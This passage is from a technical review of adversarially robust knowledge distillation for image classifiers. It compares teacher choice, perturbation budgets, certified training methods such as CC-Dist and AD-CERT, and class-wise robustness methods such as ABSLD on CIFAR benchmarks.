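Across 19 RobustBench teachers, this score had a correlation above 0.9 with the student's final robust accuracy, and the correlation was similar when the reference network was trained with TRADES. The teacher's own clean or robust accuracy did not help identify good teachers. The four teachers that Lee and Chung compared in detail had entropies of 1.906 (Chen), 1.582 (Rebuffi), 0.872 (Bartoldson) and 0.198 (Gowal) on the ResNet18's unlearnable images. Their students ranked in the same order in the SAAD experiments.

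The correlation is strong, but 15 of the 19 teachers had already appeared in those experiments, and the idea came from their confidence there, so only four provide a new test. The stand-in set is also much looser than the original. With adversarial training alone, all ten ResNet18s misclassified 8,360 images under attack and all ten classified 25,927 correctly. Each network therefore misclassified between 8,360 and 24,073 images, compared with 5,217 in the strict set.

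High entropy alone does not make a good teacher. A teacher that gave every class 10% on every image would have the highest possible entropy, 2.30, and teach its student nothing. The criterion works for choosing among networks that are already robust and, as the theorems assume, confident on the images that the student can learn. Someone who has only a confident teacher could try softening its labels as LTD does, but neither paper tests this.

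## Small and large perturbation budgets

A confident teacher harms its student through training images that the student cannot learn robustly. The number of these images depends on the perturbation budget. In an appendix to their 2026 paper, Lee and Chung repeated their count of these images for the ResNet18 at five budgets, again using 60 networks per budget. They also distilled four of the teachers from the last section into a ResNet18 and measured its robust accuracy at each budget.

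| Budget | Unlearnable images | Chen teacher | Rebuffi teacher | Bartoldson teacher | Gowal teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 38 | 80.18% | 81.42% | 79.89% | 79.46% |
| 4/255 | 642 | 72.03% | 71.13% | 66.70% | 65.47% |
| 6/255 | 2,518 | 63.37% | 62.12% | 55.05% | 52.34% |
| 8/255 | 5,217 | 55.47% | 53.48% | 44.39% | 41.85% |
| 10/255 | 7,865 | 48.11% | 44.46% | 37.27% | 35.31% |

The unlearnable images make up less than 0.1% of the training set at 2/255 and almost 16% at 10/255. The choice of teacher hardly matters at 2/255, where the best and worst students differ by two points, but at 8/255 they differ by almost 14 points.

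Lee and Chung do not name the attack they used to measure these accuracies. The results at 8/255 resemble their PGD-20 results elsewhere, so the accuracies would probably be several points lower under AutoAttack. Lee and Chung also do not explicitly say that each student was trained at the budget in its row, although they assume it in their explanation.

### Why small budgets leave more to learn

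A larger budget takes away cues that a small student could have used. Suppose that in one photograph, fur texture puts "cat" 3 logits ahead of "dog", and an attacker can reduce this lead by 0.5 for each 1/255 of budget. At 2/255 the lead is still 2, so a student that relies on texture classifies the photograph correctly. At 8/255 the lead becomes −1, and the student needs another cue, such as ear shape. A student too small to represent ear shape can fit the photograph only by memorising it.

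A larger teacher that recognises ear shape may be confident about this photograph at both budgets. The student can match that confidence at 2/255 by using texture, but trying to match it at 8/255 leads to memorisation and robust overfitting.

The number of unlearnable images does not explain the whole pattern. It rises by half between 8/255 and 10/255, yet the gap between the best and worst students narrows slightly, from 13.6 to 12.8 points. At 2/255, the Rebuffi teacher produces a better student than the Chen teacher, whose outputs have higher entropy.

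A cautious teacher also causes its student to fail on training images that it could learn. At 2/255, ten ARD students of the Chen teacher all failed on the same 3,898 training images, whereas ten networks trained without a teacher shared only 106 failures. But ten students of the Gowal teacher shared only 231 failures, and that teacher produced the worst test accuracy in the table, so fitting more of the training images seems to do little for test accuracy.

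These results compare teachers with one another. Measuring how much a student gains from distillation requires training the same student with and without it at more than one budget. Two 2026 studies of certified robustness come close to this comparison.

### Proving that no attack works

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no perturbation within the budget can change a network's correct answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which it succeeds. For each wrong class i, the verifier must show that

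```
min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of  [ z_y(x + δ) − z_i(x + δ) ]  >  0
```

where z_y is the logit of the correct class. An attack can miss adversarial examples and a verifier can fail to find a proof, so the true robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack.

Computing the minimum exactly can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Interval bound propagation (IBP) is an approximation that takes much less computation. It starts with the range of values each pixel can take and computes a range for every unit, one layer at a time. These ranges always contain the true values but are often far too wide. For example, if two units always have the same value, between 1 and 3, their difference is 0, but IBP handles the units separately and gives a range of −2 to 2 for the difference. Slower verifiers tighten such ranges by splitting the problem into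 cases.

Ordinary adversarial training produces networks that are hard to verify. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, trained a CIFAR-10 network against PGD at 2/255 and measured 73.26% accuracy under AutoAttack. With up to 600 seconds per image, the verifier certified only 1.2% of the first 500 test images. Certified training therefore includes the IBP bounds in the loss, which keeps them tight but lowers clean accuracy. Both 2026 studies use a robust teacher to recover some of that accuracy.

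### CC-Dist

De Palma's method, CC-Dist, adds a teacher to an existing form of certified training called CC-IBP:

```
Loss = CE( y, (1 − α) · m(x') + α · m_low )  +  β · Σ_i max( (lo_i − t_i)², (hi_i − t_i)² )
```

Here m(x') contains the correct class's leads over the other classes on an attacked image, and m_low contains IBP's lower bounds on those leads. The cross-entropy term treats the leads as logit differences. In the second term, t_i is one of the teacher's features (activations just before the last layer) on the clean image. The student's matching feature ranges from lo_i to hi_i, and each endpoint is a weighted average of the feature's value under attack and the corresponding IBP bound, with the same α.

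Suppose a student's feature is 1.0 under attack, IBP bounds it between 0.2 and 2.0, and the teacher's value is 0.9. With α = 0.01, the range narrows to 0.992 to 1.01 and the penalty is 0.012. With α = 0.5, the range is 0.6 to 1.5 and the penalty is 0.36, nearly all of it due to the width of the range. De Palma used 0.01 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255, so at the larger budget the second term mainly rewards tight bounds.

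Teacher and student have the same seven-layer architecture, with a different PGD-trained teacher for each budget. The table shows CIFAR-10 averages over six runs.

| Budget and measure | CC-IBP, no teacher | CC-Dist | Gain in points | Gain as a share of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255, clean | 79.83% | 81.59% | 1.76 | 2.2% |
| 2/255, AutoAttack | 69.03% | 70.62% | 1.59 | 2.3% |
| 2/255, certified | 63.51% | 64.43% | 0.92 | 1.4% |
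| 8/255, clean | 54.13% | 55.18% | 1.05 | 1.9% |
| 8/255, AutoAttack | 36.06% | 36.40% | 0.34 | 0.9% |
| 8/255, certified | 34.89% | 35.05% | 0.16 | 0.5% |

All three gains at 2/255 are larger than chance would explain, but at 8/255 only the gain in clean accuracy is. Adding a teacher to two other certified training methods, SABR and MTL-IBP, also helped more at 2/255. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 1.8 points with each method at 2/255 and by about 0.1 points at 8/255, where certified accuracy did not improve.

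De Palma attributes the difference to how closely the student can resemble its teacher. The student's clean accuracy was 7 points below the teacher's at 2/255 and 23 points below at 8/255. At 8/255, the bounds restrict the student so much that it can copy little of what the teacher has learned.

The comparison is slightly biased towards distillation. De Palma tuned settings on the test images, as is common in this field, and chose teachers by how well their students did, an option the baseline didn't have. De Palma's measurements imply that verifying the distilled network on the whole CIFAR-10 test set at 2/255 takes about 30 hours, compared with 20 hours for the network trained without a teacher.

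The gains were larger on harder datasets with a budget of 1/255. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 2.30 points on TinyImageNet (7.7% of the baseline) and by 1.60 points on a reduced version of ImageNet (9.6%). The budget and the dataset both differ from those in the CIFAR-10 experiments, so it is unclear which accounts for the larger gains.

The teacher has to be robust. At 2/255, a student trained with an ordinary teacher had 81.48% clean accuracy, about the same as with a robust teacher. Its certified accuracy was 62.52%, lower than both the 64.60% from a single run with a robust teacher and the 63.50% with no teacher.

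Taking the student's features from clean rather than attacked images in the distillation term made almost no difference. At 2/255, a version that compared features only on clean images reached 64.50% certified accuracy. This is probably because the rest of the loss already trains the student on attacked images.

### AD-CERT

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* presents AD-CERT, which keeps the teacher out of the bounds:

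```
Loss = (1 − α) · KL( t(x) ‖ s(x') ) + α · CE( y, m_low )
```

The first half of the loss is the ARD loss without hard labels, at temperature 1, and the second half is the ordinary IBP training loss. The closest method without a teacher is MTL-IBP, which uses the ordinary adversarial training loss as its first half.

Replacing the hard label with the teacher's probabilities limits how far the student has to separate the classes. If the teacher gives "cat" 60% and "dog" 30%, the student matches that ratio when its "cat" logit exceeds its "dog" logit by log 2, or about 0.69. With a hard label, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. The softer target is meant to conflict less with the IBP half of the loss.

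| Budget and measure | MTL-IBP, no teacher | AD-CERT | Gain in points | Gain as a share of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255, clean | 78.82% | 79.21% | 0.39 | 0.5% |
| 2/255, certified | 64.41% | 65.08% | 0.67 | 1.0% |
| 8/255, clean | 54.28% | 53.69% | −0.59 | −1.1% |
| 8/255, certified | 35.41% | 35.84% | 0.43 | 1.2% |

Under AutoAttack, AD-CERT had 68.39% accuracy at 2/255 and 36.69% at 8/255, but there are no matching figures for the MTL-IBP baseline. The other MTL-IBP results were taken from an earlier benchmark that uses the same software. AD-CERT's gains over MTL-IBP are also small enough for chance to matter. In a second set of AD-CERT results with the same settings, certified accuracy at 8/255 is 35.60%, which would reduce the gain at that budget to 0.19 points.

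In a direct comparison at 2/255, AD-CERT reached 65.20% certified accuracy and CC-Dist 59.80%. Most of this 5.4-point difference comes from CC-Dist doing worse than in De Palma's own experiments, where it reached 64.60% in a single run. The main reason may be that the two implementations used different teachers. De Palma also compared feature matching with one logit-matching method, and feature matching did better, 64.60% to 63.65%. It is therefore still unclear whether matching logits or features works better for certified training.

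### Clean and attacked images at two budgets

The AD-CERT experiments also include distillation without certified training. Because the teacher and student have the same architecture, the PGD-trained teacher also serves as a baseline for a student trained without a teacher.

| Training | 2/255, clean | 2/255, AutoAttack | 8/255, clean | 8/255, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, no teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | 78.95% | 42.48% |
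| Soft labels on clean images | 89.89% | 30.72% | 81.32% | 0.52% |
| Soft labels on attacked images | 88.64% | 73.62% | 77.08% | 41.64% |
| RSLAD | 87.88% | 73.32% | 76.47% | 42.38% |
| Features and hard labels on attacked images | 89.52% | 73.55% | 78.95% | 37.49% |

When distilled on clean images only, the student has about 42 points less robust accuracy than its teacher at both budgets. It keeps 42% of the teacher's robust accuracy at 2/255 but only 1% at 8/255. The clean-only student of Shao and colleagues also kept a much larger share of its teacher's robustness at 1/255 than at 8/255. Clean-only distillation may therefore be useful against very small perturbations, but it should not replace adversarial training at 8/255.

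Training with soft labels on attacked images scores 1.21 points higher than training without a teacher at a perturbation budget of 2/255, a relative gain of 1.7%. At 8/255 it scores 0.84 points lower, a relative loss of 2.0%. RSLAD gains 0.91 points at the smaller budget and loses 0.10 at the larger one.

Distillation can still help considerably at 8/255 when the teacher is larger than the student. In *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) used RSLAD to distil a WideResNet trained with TRADES into a ResNet18 trained at 8/255. The student had 51.25% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 46.44% for adversarial training without a teacher and 48.17% for TRADES.

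The evidence that gains shrink as the budget grows comes from students the same size as their teachers. A large teacher could supply robust features that the student would not learn by itself, and these may help more at 8/255 than at smaller budgets. Testing this would require training a small student at each budget, with and without a large teacher trained for that budget.

### Budgets and norms outside training

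A certificate covers only the type of perturbation that the verifier checked, up to the budget it checked. A proof at 2/255 also covers 1/255, but not 3/255. De Palma notes that high certified accuracy does not generally guarantee robustness to other kinds of perturbation, or to the same perturbations on images very different from the training data.

A certificate covers little outside its own norm. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ proof at 8/255 covers every change with a Euclidean (ℓ2) length of up to 0.031, because no single value can change by more than that. Carlini and Wagner needed an average ℓ2 change of 0.33 to fool an undefended CIFAR-10 network, about ten times as much. The certificate also doesn't cover an attack that turns a single pixel from black to white, a change about 32 times the budget. A certified student may well resist such attacks to some extent, but showing this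 requires a separate test or proof.

Most studies train and test students distilled on adversarial examples at 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, and measurements at other budgets or in other norms are hard to find. Results at 8/255 don't show how quickly robustness declines as the budget grows to 12/255 or 16/255.

*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) uses a better evaluation method, which compares whole curves of accuracy against perturbation size. It tests 30 defenses over a range of budgets and under four norms, including norms that a defense was not trained on. Two students with equal accuracy at 8/255 could have very different curves, and a user who expects larger or different perturbations would need to know which student's accuracy declines more slowly.

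### Stronger attacks

Zhao and colleagues also tested their networks with several attacks. These are the results for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the accuracy on the worst of the ten classes. ABSLD is their own distillation method.

| Training | FGSM | PGD | C&W | AutoAttack | AutoAttack, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 56.71% | 49.34% | 48.99% | 46.44% | 16.80% |
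| TRADES | 56.65% | 51.78% | 49.15% | 48.17% | 25.90% |
| RSLAD | 59.51% | 54.00% | 52.51% | 51.25% | 25.50% |
| AdaAD | 59.70% | 53.82% | 52.30% | 50.91% | 24.70% |
| ABSLD | 59.83% | 54.50% | 51.77% | 50.25% | 31.00% |

RSLAD's accuracy is 8.3 points lower under AutoAttack than under FGSM, and that of TRADES is 8.5 points lower. RSLAD leads TRADES by about three points under either attack, so the benefit of this teacher is not an artefact of weak testing. Rankings based on FGSM can still be misleading. BAT, a form of adversarial training without a teacher, had the highest accuracy under FGSM in the full comparison, at 60.97%, but its accuracy under C&W was 47.49%, lower than that of plain adversarial training.

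On CIFAR-100, the RSLAD student's accuracy fell from 34.50% under FGSM to 26.46% under AutoAttack. This drop of 8.0 points is close to the drop on CIFAR-10, but here it is almost a quarter of the accuracy under FGSM.

### The weakest classes

An average over all classes can hide a class that is easy to attack. Under AutoAttack, the RSLAD student had 25.50% accuracy on its worst class, half its average across classes. TRADES without a teacher had 25.90% on its worst class. The teacher therefore didn't improve accuracy on the worst class, although it raised average robustness by three points. With MobileNetV2, RSLAD raised the average by 4.4 points over TRADES and the worst class by 1.8.

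Anti-bias soft label distillation (ABSLD), which *Improving Adversarial Robust Fairness via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2023) introduced, tries to correct this with a separate temperature for each class. It builds on RSLAD. After each epoch, the algorithm compares the student's error on each class with the average over all classes:

```
τ_k ← τ_k − 0.1 · ( R_k − R_avg ) / max_j | R_j − R_avg |
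```

R_k is the student's average cross-entropy on attacked images of class k, and τ_k is the temperature of the teacher's labels for that class. All temperatures start at 1, and the initial step size is 0.1. If R_k is 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 for three classes, the first temperature falls by 0.1, the second stays the same and the third rises by 0.1. A second set of temperatures works the same way for clean images. The student's own temperature stays at 1.

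Lower temperatures give the hard classes sharper labels, which give the student a stronger training signal. Suppose the teacher labels an image of a cat 60% cat, 25% dog and 15% truck. A temperature of 0.5, the lowest that ABSLD normally allows, raises the cat probability to 81%, while a temperature of 5, the highest, lowers it to 39%.

Zhao and colleagues first tested the idea without a teacher. They adversarially trained a ResNet18 on smoothed hard labels, using either the same smoothing for every class or less smoothing for the hard classes and more for the easy ones. Unequal smoothing raised robust accuracy from 24.2% to 30.2% on one of the two hardest classes and from 30.9% to 39.1% on the other, while the average hardly changed.

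In distillation, accuracy on the weakest classes improved, but average accuracy fell somewhat. The figures below are accuracies under AutoAttack. For CIFAR-100, "worst" means the average accuracy over the worst tenth of the classes.

| Dataset and student | RSLAD, average | ABSLD, average | RSLAD, worst | ABSLD, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 51.25% | 50.25% | 25.50% | 31.00% |
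| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 50.67% | 48.71% | 23.90% | 30.30% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 26.46% | 25.39% | 3.70% | 5.60% |
| CIFAR-100, MobileNetV2 | 26.32% | 24.57% | 3.30% | 6.70% |

On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the worst class rose by about six points, while average accuracy fell by one or two. Each class has only 1,000 test images, so a difference of a point or two in one class could easily be chance, but six points is probably real. An attacker can still fool the student on about 70% of the images in its weakest class, and on more than 90% in the weakest tenth of CIFAR-100 classes.

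ABSLD's sharper labels for hard classes may also conflict with Lee and Chung's findings. Hard classes probably contain many of the images that a small student cannot learn robustly, and confident labels encourage the student to memorise these images. This memorisation could explain some of the lost average accuracy, as could the weaker supervision on easy classes. One test would be to sharpen the labels only for the images in hard classes that the student can learn.

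Unequal robustness is also a concern in distillation that uses synthetic images because the original training data is unavailable. *FERD* (2025) points out that existing methods of this kind generate the same number of images for every class, although some classes are harder to make robust. It proposes generating more images for the weaker classes, which changes the training data but not the temperature.
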